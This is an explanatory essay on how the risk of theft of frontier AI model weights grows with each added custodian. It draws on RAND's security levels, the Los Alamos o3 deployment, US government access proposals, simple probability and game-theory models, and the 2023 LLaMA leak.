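# The proliferation risk added by each additional custodian of frontier model weights

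## What is a custodian of model weights, and who holds copies already?

A trained large AI model is a set of files containing numbers called *weights*, the parameters that training adjusts until the model predicts text, images or code well. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies keep the weights of their most capable ("frontier") models to themselves and sell only the use of the models. These weights are *closed*, whereas the developer of an *open-weight model* lets anyone download the files. A *custodian* is an organisation that physically holds a usable copy of closed weights.

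Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, with or without the developer's consent. So it matters how many organisations have one, and in the United States the number has begun to grow. A nuclear weapons laboratory began running an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer in 2025. That year two senators proposed letting the Department of Energy ask developers for weights, and in 2026 the White House set up a scheme for the government to examine unreleased models. The *marginal risk* of one more copy is how much it adds to the overall chance of theft, given the copies that already exist. People disagree about whether this risk is large, small or, in some arrangements, negative.

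### Why the file is enough

To answer a question, a chatbot's program turns the words into numbers, multiplies them through many layers of weights, and calculates a probability for each possible next word fragment, or *token*. It picks one and repeats the process. The program is fairly short, and a competent engineer who knows the model's architecture (the layout of its layers) can write one, but nearly all the expense of developing the model went into finding the weights.

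The US research organisation RAND (2024) put figures on that gap in a study of how to protect weights. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. Those models are now far behind the frontier, but the figures illustrate how much more it costs to train a model than to run one. To rebuild a model from scratch, a rival needs the computing power, the training data and the developer's accumulated techniques. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only machines to run the model on and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weight files may reveal.

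Weights also happen to be the part of a model that a company has some hope of locking up. An engineer can carry the architecture out of the building in her head. Frontier weights run to terabytes, so nobody memorises them, and a transfer of that size ought to show up on a monitored network. (It is still only a few portable drives' worth.)

A leak of model weights is permanent. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. According to RAND, most intrusions by the most persistent hacking groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Noticing would not help much, because the developer can close the account of a customer who misuses a model on its servers but can't shut off a stolen copy running on the thief's. If the thief posts the files online, everyone who downloads them can pass them on, and guarding the remaining copies becomes pointless.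 By 2024, RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, permanently leaked models that had been among the most capable of their time.

### Holding a copy, querying a model and looking inside one

Most people who use a frontier model never have access to its weights. They send text to the developer's servers, usually through an application programming interface (API), and receive text back. A developer can serve millions of customers this way without adding a custodian. Querying does carry some risk, since an attacker can train an imitation on a model's answers, and RAND includes this technique, called *distillation*, in its catalogue of attacks. But the attacker still has to train a model, and the result only imitates the original.

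Researchers who study how a model arrives at its output need *white-box access*, which means they can read the model's internal computations and sometimes change them partway through. This doesn't strictly require a copy of the weights. A researcher could log in to the developer's machines and inspect the model's internal states through software that has no download function. RAND recommends a similar arrangement for a company's own staff, in which authorised people work with the weights only through an interface that makes copying hard, because most uses do not require free access to the whole file. Whether white-box access makes a researcher a custodian therefore depends on whose machines the model is running on.

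The word "usable" matters in the definition too, because an organisation can do little with an encrypted file if it lacks the key. A cloud company that rents servers to a developer is harder to classify. The contract may forbid the company to look at the weights, but its machines have to decrypt them to run the model. *Confidential computing*, hardware that keeps data encrypted even while a processor is working on it, should reduce this exposure. RAND's experts were close to unanimous that it was the right next step, though in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for production. Until it is reliable enough, a host with physical control of the server counts as a custodian.

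One custodian may also keep copies at several *sites*, meaning separate facilities or separately administered computing environments. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a model needs protection. Four of these (training, research, internal use and the public API) are part of a developer's own business, though the developer may run any of them on rented machines. In the fifth, "on-premises deployment", a separate organisation runs the model independently, so each such deployment creates a new custodian.

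### Five levels of protection

How safe any of these copies is depends on who tries to steal it, so RAND sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. It defined a security level (SL) for each class as what a system would need to hold off those attackers. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and had the experts rate how feasible each was for each class of attacker. It assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level at which the attack it stops becomes a realistic possibility.

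| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights only on servers, in a small number of monitored systems |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant interfaces, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
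| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can run more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight layers |

SL3 is the first level that covers insiders. A system that fully meets SL2 may still be helpless against one angry employee, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. RAND describes an SL4 system as one that can "likely" thwart its attackers, but an SL5 system only as one that could plausibly be claimed to do so. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 benchmark includes protection equivalent to what the US government requires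 for its most closely held secrets.

The upper half of the scale is less settled than the lower half. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that had made the theft a priority. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights are not secure unless the number of authorised people falls to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

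A security level describes a single system, so a developer that keeps copies of its weights in three places may have a different level at each. A statement that a company "is at SL3" may therefore be true of only some of its copies.

### The copies that exist now

Announcements about AI deployments rarely mention weights, so counting custodians takes some inference. Every developer has copies on the clusters where it trains, studies and serves its models. If a developer runs its models on rented servers, the cloud host holds copies too.

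Classified military networks are the third kind. In early May 2026 Reuters, in *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*, reported that the Pentagon had announced agreements the previous week with seven AI companies to deploy their technology on the Defence Department's classified networks. Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, was not one of the seven. Reuters did not specify who hosts the weights, which could be in a government data centre or a cloud company's facility with cleared staff. But a computer that cannot reach the public internet cannot query a commercial service there, so a copy of every model in use on such a network has to exist somewhere inside the closed network.

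More of these copies are likely. On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued NSPM-11, which orders the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's summary in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The directive also requires the Energy Secretary, among others, to help companies improve the security of data centres and advanced AI technology.

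The fourth kind of holder is the national laboratory, and here there is one well-documented case.

### Los Alamos and the Venado supercomputer

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico is one of three laboratories, along with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, that do the scientific work behind the US nuclear arsenal. All three answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos announced that it would install OpenAI's latest "o-series" models on Venado, a supercomputer it had inaugurated the year before (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The o-series are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

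The laboratory's own word was "install," which suggests a local copy of the model rather than a customer account. The announcement also said that the machine would go onto a secure, classified network, as a shared resource for researchers from all three laboratories. Axios, in *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, added that OpenAI and Microsoft would together deploy o1 "or another" model of the series.

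By 28 August 2025, Venado was running o3 on its Nvidia processors, which include 2,560 of the combined type favoured for AI work, after moving to a classified network earlier that year (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). A parallel release from the National Nuclear Security Administration, *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025), uses "o-series" instead of "o3". The planned uses included studying how plutonium ages and checking safeguards against biological threats. Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, called it the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security work on a government computer of this kind.

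Neither the January nor the August announcement contains the word "weights", but it is fairly safe to infer that Los Alamos is a custodian. If o3 runs on Venado's processors, its weights are in Venado's memory, and Los Alamos has physical control of Venado. As far as the announcements show, the laboratory is the only new custodian, because researchers at Livermore and Sandia share the machine and need no copies of their own.

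This affects how one counts the *insider pool*, meaning everyone whose legitimate access would let them take the weights or help someone else take them. Staff at three laboratories can use the model. A physicist who types questions into it has much the same access as any other customer, except that she has an account on the network where the files are stored. The administrators who maintain the storage, and anyone who can open the racks, are much better placed to take the weights. The announcements do not give the size of either group or identify who holds the encryption keys, if the files are encrypted.

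The two texts also omit the date a model arrived. Venado was not yet on the classified network when the parties signed, so the weights may have arrived before or after it moved there. If they arrived before, a copy spent some time on a less protected machine, and the risk depends on security during that period as well as after the move.

OpenAI was meanwhile selling o3 to the public from other servers, so the Venado copy was an *added copy*, one that exists alongside the others. A *substituted copy* would have taken the place of a copy that OpenAI or a cloud host deleted or never made. The August announcement described plans for another AI machine at Los Alamos in 2026, for basic science, and for more work with OpenAI and Nvidia, but it did not name a model for the new machine.

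### Proposals for more government copies, or more access

Three further arrangements could widen the circle. They differ in how plainly they involve the files themselves.

A U.S. Senate bill would let the Department of Energy request model weights from developers. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on 29 September of that year. It would set up a testing programme within the Department for any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Section 4 would require developers to give the Energy Secretary, on request, any materials the programme needs, which may include "model weights or other adjustable parameters" (item C). A developer that refused a valid request could not deploy the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

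The U.S. Senate bill, still a proposal in February 2026, would let the Secretary request model weights. The Secretary might never do so, or might ask only for the code and training details. The bill has very little on how the Department would handle weights after receiving them. It calls for a "secure" programme and classified testing, but it sets no security level for storage, no limit on the number of sites and no date for deletion, and it does not name the laboratory that would do the work. It also calls for independent third-party assessments where feasible, and the assessors would need some form of access too.

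The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models for national security risks, has testing agreements with five developers. It made the first two in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 its parent agency, NIST, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson told Axios that the two older partnerships continue under revised terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). By then CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

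The reports cited here don't establish whether developers give the US government copies of model weights for testing. The original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, were for NIST to "receive access to major new models" before and after release, which a login would satisfy. Reuters wrote that developers frequently "hand over" versions with the safety guardrails stripped back. That sounds more like a file, but it could also mean giving testers a private address on the developer's own servers. *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, in The Decoder, reports that the new deals allow testing in classified settings. This would require bringing in a copy if the testing happens on a closed government network, but not if cleared staff use secret test questions at a company's secure facility. The standing of CAISI, the NIST office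 responsible for the testing, has also become uncertain. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, CAISI had to take its May announcement down soon after publishing it, while the White House was working on a different plan.

That plan was Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gives the lead roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and leaves CAISI out. Under section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the agencies design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government "access to covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered. The order rules out mandatory licensing and does not contain the word "weights". It does require terms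 on cybersecurity and insider risk, which would suit a weights file held by the government but would suit login details for an unreleased model nearly as well.

The framework might answer the question, but the White House has not published it, and what is known comes from people who attended briefings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 4 August 2026) that during the 30 days the models would be "stored in high-security environments", with detailed access logs and limits on employees' access. That description fits both a government data centre and a locked-down part of the developer's own cluster, but only the government data centre would create a custodian. It is also unclear whose employees are meant. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) took the phrase to suggest limits on the company's own staff, which would be odd if the only worry were a copy held by the government.

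Industry has not found the framework much clearer. The White House showed it to companies at a meeting in early August but did not let anyone scan or photograph it. A month later, sources told Axios for another *Scoop* (2026) that it was still undecided who reviews the models or has access to them. Even so, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Participants do not have to disclose that they took part or what they handed over. The framework was still not public in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* for the legal publication Lawfare.

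The Los Alamos deployment almost certainly involved weights, and the Senate bill would allow the government to demand them. The public wording for the CAISI agreements and the executive order is "access", which could mean access with or without a copy of the weights.

### The disagreement about one more copy

RAND's study, by Sella Nevo and five colleagues, supports the case against adding custodians. Its 38 ways to steal weights include exploiting additional, less secure copies, which lets a thief bypass the main defences however well the developer protects its own copy. Nevo and colleagues also argue that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. This is a strong argument when applied to custodians, because each new organisation has its own network, suppliers and administrators, and someone has to move the weights there. An added copy does not make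 the developer's copy any safer, so even at an excellent site it can only raise the total chance of theft. Even at SL2, near the bottom of its security scale, RAND wants companies to gather their copies into a few controlled systems. The Congressional Research Service has a related worry about Executive Order 14409, that federal systems could become a target if they accumulate sensitive details of many developers' models.

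The people on the other side have mostly acted on their view without arguing it in terms of theft. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill rests on the assumption that the Energy Department can be trusted with weights. Mason's laboratory and OpenAI acted on the same assumption with a real model, and their announcements are about science and national advantage. The best argument for their position starts from RAND's own findings. Nevo and colleagues do not believe that off-the-shelf tools and standard industry practice can defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. They want top-level protection to include an isolated network and safeguards equal to those for the most secret government material, and weapons laboratories have worked under similar requirements for decades. A developer that serves customers online cannot isolate its working copies in this way. A foreign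 intelligence service that wants the weights will presumably go where they are easiest to get. If that is a commercial data centre, an additional copy on a classified network adds little risk, because it is harder to steal than the copy the spies can already reach. If the laboratory's copy replaces one on a commercial host, the total chance of theft could even fall.

RAND does not draw that conclusion, and it did not rate Los Alamos or any other laboratory. A classified network is also not the same as SL5. But the two positions are closer than they sound, because an added copy may raise the chance of theft by very little. They differ on the size of the increase, which depends on how secure the new site is compared with the weakest existing one, and on whether the thieves who would target the new site are already targeting the existing ones.

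## How does the chance of theft change with each added copy?

In 2024, RAND gave AI developers eight urgent priorities for protecting weights. Two of them were to keep all copies on a few monitored systems and to give fewer people access to the weights. RAND thought a developer could carry out most of the eight within about a year, but found that developers had not yet done so comprehensively.

A security team can log, encrypt and guard only the copies it knows about, so RAND calls centralising them a prerequisite for many other forms of control. The copies that cause trouble are often ones made for a good reason and then neglected, such as a backup or a file left over from training. RAND's examples come from ordinary data. A thief stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop, which held records on 17.5 million people. Attackers broke into a less secure environment where Uber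 kept backups of its user databases.

At SL3 the advice becomes mandatory. The weights are kept in a small number of centrally managed locations. Each new copy needs the approval of several people, including a senior executive, and at most 20 people are able to make one. No third-party service has access to the weights. A later RAND study, on protecting the techniques that developers accumulate, observes that these are harder to protect than weights because they are more spread out. Each new custodian reduces this advantage by adding to the places where the weights are held.

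Still, "a small number" means more than one copy, since RAND allows separate copies for training, research and production. RAND wrote its rules for a single organisation protecting its own files. The rules don't cover how the risk changes when an approved copy goes to a different organisation with better security than the developer has, so that has to be calculated.

### The simplest model

Suppose that copies of the weights sit at several sites, and that site *i* has a chance pᵢ of losing its copy to a thief in a given year. Suppose also that a theft at one site makes a theft at another neither more nor less likely. The weights stay safe only if every site holds, so the chance of at least one theft is

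P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

One more site multiplies the chance that everything holds by (1 − p_new). The rise in P is therefore

marginal risk = p_new × (1 − P_existing)

Adding a site never lowers the overall chance of theft, as long as the other sites' chances stay the same. But the same site adds less to that chance when the existing copies are badly protected. If thieves already have a 90% chance of getting the weights, a new site with a 10% chance of theft adds one percentage point, because nine times out of ten the weights stolen from it would have been stolen elsewhere anyway.

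This small increase should not reassure anyone, since it is small only because the weights have probably been stolen already. A developer with poorly secured servers could use the same argument to approve any number of further sites, one at a time, because each would add little to the existing risk. If the developer later secures its servers, the extra sites will account for a larger share of the remaining risk, even though the sites themselves haven't changed.

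The formula also counts only the first theft. That is right if the first thief posts the files online. But if the first thief is an intelligence service that keeps them to itself, a second theft by a criminal gang does further harm that the formula leaves out.

### An example with made-up numbers

This illustration assumes an annual chance of theft of 20% at a developer, 10% at a commercial host, and 2% at a national laboratory. It starts with the developer and one host, which is roughly the arrangement OpenAI described in October 2023. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI as saying that it did not distribute its unreleased and proprietary weights beyond itself and Microsoft.

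- Developer and host only: 1 − 0.80 × 0.90 = 28.0%
- Laboratory as an added copy: 1 − 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 29.4%
- Laboratory in place of the host: 1 − 0.80 × 0.98 = 21.6%

The laboratory's copy raises the total risk of theft by 1.4 percentage points if it is added to the existing copies, but lowers it by 6.4 points, or almost a quarter, if it replaces the host's copy. An opponent who says the laboratory's copy raises the risk and a supporter who says it lowers the risk can therefore both be right, because they are describing different arrangements. The reduction comes entirely from deleting the host's copy. If the developer deleted that copy and gave the laboratory nothing, the total would be 20%.

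Under these assumptions, replacing one copy with another lowers the total chance of theft whenever the new site is safer than the old one, however well the developer protects its own copy. This helps the supporters' case, but real substitutions are harder to find than the example suggests. A weapons laboratory can't serve a company's paying customers, so the host that serves them keeps its copy. For this reason, the Los Alamos copy of o3 was an additional copy.

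A laboratory could more plausibly replace a cloud company's government facility, one with cleared staff and its own closed network. If such a facility has a 3% chance of theft, the total chance across the developer, the public host and the government cloud is 30.2%. Replacing the government cloud with the laboratory lowers the total slightly, to 29.4%, but only once the cloud company has deleted its files. Until then, the laboratory's copy is an additional one, even if it is a replacement under the contract.

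### When could an added copy pay for itself?

An added copy can lower the total chance of theft only if it reduces the risk to other copies. Government help is the most obvious way this could happen. An agency that uses a model has a reason to protect it, and could share intelligence about attackers or send specialists to test the developer's defences.

In the example, the help has to be good enough that the developer and the laboratory together are at least as safe as the developer was alone. The host appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. If d is the developer's new chance of theft, the condition is

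(1 − d) × 0.98 > 0.80

which means that d must fall from 20% to below 18.4%. That isn't much to ask. A determined effort by a capable agency might well cut a developer's risk by a twelfth.

However, this benefit counts in the copy's favor only if the help depends on the laboratory having a copy. The June 2026 directive NSPM-11 already orders such help without requiring that a laboratory hold the weights. If the government would send its specialists anyway, the weights are at greater risk with a laboratory copy than without one.

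The condition also gets stricter as the developer's security improves. If a single well-protected site has a 2% chance of theft, adding a second site with the same chance raises the total to 3.96%. To keep the total at 2%, the original site's risk would have to fall to zero.

The increase is 2.0 percentage points where the risk nearly doubles and 1.4 where it rises from 28.0% to 29.4%, which is not a large difference in expected thefts. The laboratory's share of the total risk differs much more. If the copies elsewhere are leaky, improving the laboratory's security would be a poor use of money. When the only other copy is at a good site, the laboratory accounts for half the risk, and the developer could spend any amount on its own defences without getting the total below 2%. Since developers are supposed to be working towards that better baseline, anyone signing a long agreement to place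 copies at a laboratory ought to judge it against the security the developer expects to have in a few years as well as what it has now.

The total risk also depends on the number of sites. Adding ten laboratories with a 2% risk each to the original developer and host would raise the total from 28.0% to 41.2%. Nobody has proposed adding ten, but if one added copy is acceptable because it adds only 1.4 points, the same argument applies equally well to the next one.

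### Changing the assumptions

Sites don't really fail independently, and thieves don't strike at random. Each row of the table below changes only one assumption from the example. The inputs are again invented.

| Assumption | Developer and host | Laboratory added | Laboratory replaces host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sites | 28.0% | 29.4% | 21.6% |
| Half the laboratory's risk comes from a software flaw that opens every site at once | 27.3% | 28.0% | 20.8% |
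| One attacker makes one attempt, at the weakest site | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Attackers waste on the laboratory one of five operations they would have aimed at the developer | 28.0% | 26.2% | 18.0% |
| Other secrets at the laboratory attract more attacks and triple its risk to 6% | 28.0% | 32.3% | 24.8% |
| Six deliveries of new models a year, each with a 0.5% chance of theft | 28.0% | 31.5% | 23.9% |

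Different custodians run many of the same programs on similar chips. According to RAND, this appeals to state hacking groups because a flaw in widely used software is expensive to find but cheap to reuse, although each break-in carries the risk that a victim will notice and the flaw will become public. Such flaws are not rare. OpenSSL, a leading program for encrypting internet traffic, had 21 reported high-severity vulnerabilities in the nine years after its maintainers began grading them. The software that runs AI models is younger, and RAND considers it less secure than what most engineers are used to.

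If each site's own chance of theft stays the same, another copy adds less risk when the sites share flaws. Part of the laboratory's 2% chance then falls in years when the weights are also stolen from the developer. In the table, this overlap halves the risk the laboratory adds. If the laboratory never suffers a theft unless another site does too, its copy adds no risk.

There is a catch in "stays the same". Someone who arrived at 2% by thinking about fences and security clearances, and forgot the software, should raise the figure before claiming the discount. (An isolated network does help here, since an attacker on the internet can't reach a vulnerable program directly.)

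Connecting a new custodian's site to existing ones raises the risk to the old copies, in addition to the risk of theft from the new site. In one of RAND's examples, attackers broke into a heating and air-conditioning contractor and used its access to enter the network of the retailer Target. If a developer's engineers maintain the model at a laboratory, and their accounts or update channels lead back to the developer, a break-in at either site raises the chance of one at the other.

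The argument that a hardened facility adds little risk assumes that thieves go wherever the weights are easiest to get, which is reasonable for some attackers. If one attacker makes one attempt, the overall chance of theft is then the highest of the individual chances. That is the developer's 20%, and adding a laboratory with a 2% chance doesn't raise it.

But it also removes the benefit of substitution. The attacker would not have targeted the host at 10%, so replacing the host with the laboratory leaves the total chance of theft at 20%. Supporters of a laboratory copy therefore can't claim both that adding it leaves the risk unchanged and that substituting it for the host lowers the risk by 6.4 points. They could claim both benefits only if the laboratory copy replaced the weakest one.

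The laboratory's safety in this scenario also depends on another custodian being easier to steal from. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2007) analyses a defender who spreads resources over several locations and an attacker who sees the result and then chooses a target. Strengthening one location makes an attack on the others more likely. A developer that hardens its own servers therefore makes theft from the laboratory more likely, so an estimate made while the developer was an easy target would be out of date.

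In Bier's model the defender does not know the attacker's preferences, which is also realistic for model weights. An intelligence service that has already recruited someone at a laboratory will find the laboratory the easiest site to steal from, even if every other thief would start with the host. With enough different attackers, each site is the easiest target for at least one of them, and the total chance of theft rises back towards the value given by the simple formula.

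A related 2007 paper by Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, also called *Choosing What to Protect*, found that the defender prefers to allocate protection centrally. Separate custodians can't easily do this. OpenAI has no say over the Energy Department's guards, and the Department can't choose to spend its next security dollar on OpenAI's data centre, even if it would do more good there.

Attackers with limited effort may have less left for the developer if they also target the laboratory, because serious operations take people and time. In the table, they would otherwise mount five equally promising operations against the developer, with a combined 20% chance of success. If they use one of the five on the laboratory instead, the developer's risk drops to 16.3% and the total risk is lower than with no laboratory copy.

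This happens only if the attacker makes a mistake, though. A well-informed thief diverts effort to the laboratory only if the theft is more likely to succeed there, so the extra option can't leave the thief worse off. It would be optimistic to count on foreign intelligence services to misjudge which American sites are poorly defended.

Economists have studied the case where both sides spend their effort intelligently. In Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, one version has a defender who must hold every target and an attacker who needs just one. Both decide how much force to commit to each target, and the larger force wins. The attacker never strikes more than one target, but chooses it at random so that the defender has to guard them all. Kovenock and Roberson summarise the balance in a single number, the defender's relative strength:

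α = v_D / (n × v_A)

Here v_D is what success is worth to the defender, v_A is what it is worth to the attacker, and n is the number of targets. When α is at least 1, the attacker attacks with probability 1/α, and the model's solution implies that half of the attacks succeed. Suppose the weights are worth ten times as much to the defender as to the attacker. With two sites, the chance of an attack is 20% and the chance of a theft is 10%. With three sites, these rise to 30% and 15%. In this model, the third site adds as much risk as the second did.

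All the targets there are equally easy to defend, an assumption that supporters of laboratories would dispute. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, give the defender an advantage on each front, which is closer to the supporters' case. Having multiple fronts is still a considerable handicap, and when there are many, the defender's payoff falls to zero despite the advantage. This result is evidence against copying weights to dozens of hardened sites, but it tells us less about the difference between two custodians and three.

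The two models also differ in that Kovenock and Roberson's attacker strikes one target, while Clark and Konrad's strikes all of them at once. State hackers can probably do some of each. RAND cites a report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, so a leading state can make several routine attempts on the holders of one model, and for those the simple formula is a fair approximation. Even such states can mount few of the painstaking operations that SL5 is meant to stop, and an attacker that can mount only one has to choose a site.

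A copy of the weights may be a richer target if its custodian also holds other secrets. Spies were interested in nuclear weapons laboratories long before the laboratories had AI models, and an intruder who came for weapons data may also take weights stored on the same network. A single break-in would yield still more at a government site that collects several developers' models, an accumulation that worries the Congressional Research Service.

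Tripling the laboratory's risk to 6% raises the chance of theft added by its copy from 1.4 percentage points to 4.3. Replacing an existing host with the laboratory still lowers the overall chance of theft as long as the laboratory is less risky than that host, whose risk is 10% in the example.

The counterargument is that secrets valuable enough to attract spies also give their owners reason to spend more on security. In Kovenock and Roberson's formula, doubling both the attacker's prize and the defender's stake leaves α unchanged. I would not rely heavily on this, because the two do not necessarily rise together.

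A yearly risk of 2% applies to a copy that stays in one place. But frontier models go out of date within months, so a laboratory that wants a current one needs a new copy several times a year. Each time, someone has to take the weights out of the developer's protected storage and bring them into a network designed to keep outside material out.

With six deliveries a year and a 0.5% chance of theft each time, the deliveries alone add a 3.0% risk, more than the laboratory's own 2%. The 0.5% could easily be much too high. If the files are encrypted and the key travels separately, a thief who steals the drive gets nothing usable. The machines at either end are a bigger worry, and so are leftover copies. RAND gives several examples of companies that threw out hard drives without properly destroying the data. The host also receives new models, but its 10% already includes that risk.

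A very secure site might add little to the chance of theft. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities, with strict internal partitions and links that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. RAND believes they can be built today with proven technology and recommends them for national security work. If one had a yearly theft risk of 0.2%, it would add 0.14 percentage points to the example's total.

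However, the design has limited connectivity, restricted physical access and fixed software. That would suit an agency content to run one model for a long time, but it would make it awkward to host a model that the developer replaces every two months. It may therefore be hard to have both the very low risk and a steady supply of new models.

### What each custodian has reason to spend

So far, the chance of theft at each site has been fixed. In practice, custodians decide how much to spend on protection, and each one's decision affects how much it is worthwhile for the others to spend.

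Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished several ways that individual contributions can combine into a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contributed. Economists usually sum the contributions. Under the *weakest-link* rule, the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets, while under the *best-shot* rule the largest one does. Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions fall less far short of the ideal amount under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum. That is mildly encouraging for model weights, where no custodian can rely on another's care to keep them safe.

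Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the same distinction to computer systems. Varian found that in the weakest-link case, the party that gets the least benefit per unit of cost determines how reliable the system is. Once the other parties match that party's effort, they gain nothing by doing more. Reliability declines as more parties join, because the weakest member of a larger group is likely to be weaker. If all the parties have the same costs and benefits, though, the number of parties doesn't affect how much effort each one makes.

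So it matters which custodian has the least to lose. If the weights leak, the developer loses its main product, while a laboratory loses the exclusivity of a tool it can keep using. The laboratory will still maintain its gates and clearances, because they also protect its own secrets. But it might neglect measures that protect only the weights, such as restricting who can copy the files, limiting how fast data can leave the server and deleting superseded models, because these are inconvenient and protect someone else's property.

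Varian's model fits custodians of weights only partly. In his model, the lowest effort alone decides the outcome, whereas in the simple formula every site adds to the risk, so even a good custodian can reduce it somewhat by improving. His remedy applies reasonably well in either case. Under the weakest-link rule, making each party pay for any failure does not in general produce the right effort, but a *negligence rule* can. A court or regulator sets a standard of care, and a party that falls below it pays the others' losses. For weights, the standard could be a minimum security level for every site, which Hawley and Blumenthal's bill lacks.

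### The missing measurements

Nobody has measured the yearly chance of theft at any of these sites. The closest thing is a set of feasibility scores, from 1 to 5, that RAND collected from its experts. Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 protection. It is a rounded summary of opinions, which RAND describes as a conceptual centre of mass rather than a mathematical average. There is no sound way to convert these scores into a yearly chance of theft at Microsoft or Los Alamos.

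Counting past thefts would not solve this. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based on public cases would be too low, probably by different amounts for companies and classified sites.

The other inputs are no better known. They include how often one flaw would open two custodians' systems in the same year, how many attackers move on to a laboratory when a developer tightens its security, how much risk a delivery adds, and how much safer government help makes a developer. Some sensible guesses about these inputs imply that an added copy adds almost no risk, while others imply that it is several times as risky as the laboratory's own record would suggest.

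Deciding whether to substitute one copy for another takes less information than deciding whether to add one. A substitution requires only a judgement that the new site, including deliveries to it, is safer than the site that will delete its copy. A competent inspector with access to both sites could make that judgement without estimating the chance of theft at either. Knowing which site is safer is not enough to justify an added copy, because even the safest site in the country adds some risk. The case for adding a copy depends on how large that risk is and what the government gives in return.

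## What has happened when weights were entrusted to outsiders?

Meta and the French company Mistral each gave outsiders copies of a model's weights that later appeared on the public internet. Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023 and a Mistral model leaked in January 2024. RAND was referring to these cases when it counted at least one leak, and arguably two. Both models are long obsolete and neither had much protection, so the leaks are a poor guide to what would happen at a weapons laboratory, but no later case is as well documented.

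### LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a family of four language models, the largest with 65 billion parameters. OpenAI and Google let people use their best models only through a website or an API, but Meta sent the weights themselves to researchers whose applications it approved, making each recipient a custodian. Meta said it would consider applications case by case from academics, industrial laboratories, and people in government and civil society, and its licence ruled out commercial use, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

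The arrangement lasted about a week, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. On 3 March someone uploaded the files as a torrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central server. A link appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and spread quickly. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that someone also filed a request on Meta's own code page to add the torrent to the official instructions.

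Meta did not deny the leak, but told reporters that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it still thought its release strategy was right. Within days it was sending takedown notices, and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, removed the copies Meta had identified. The torrent stayed available because it had no host to which Meta could send a notice. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta was in the worst position, with a model still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who went looking for it.

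Meta's statement did not name a culprit. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had carelessly left a unique identifier for tracing leaks in the files, but the other accounts do not confirm this. The leaker may have been an approved researcher or someone who got approval under false pretences. Approval may not have been hard to get. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* cites numerous Reddit comments saying that Meta gave access "without much questioning". This is hearsay, but a leak within a week is consistent with it.

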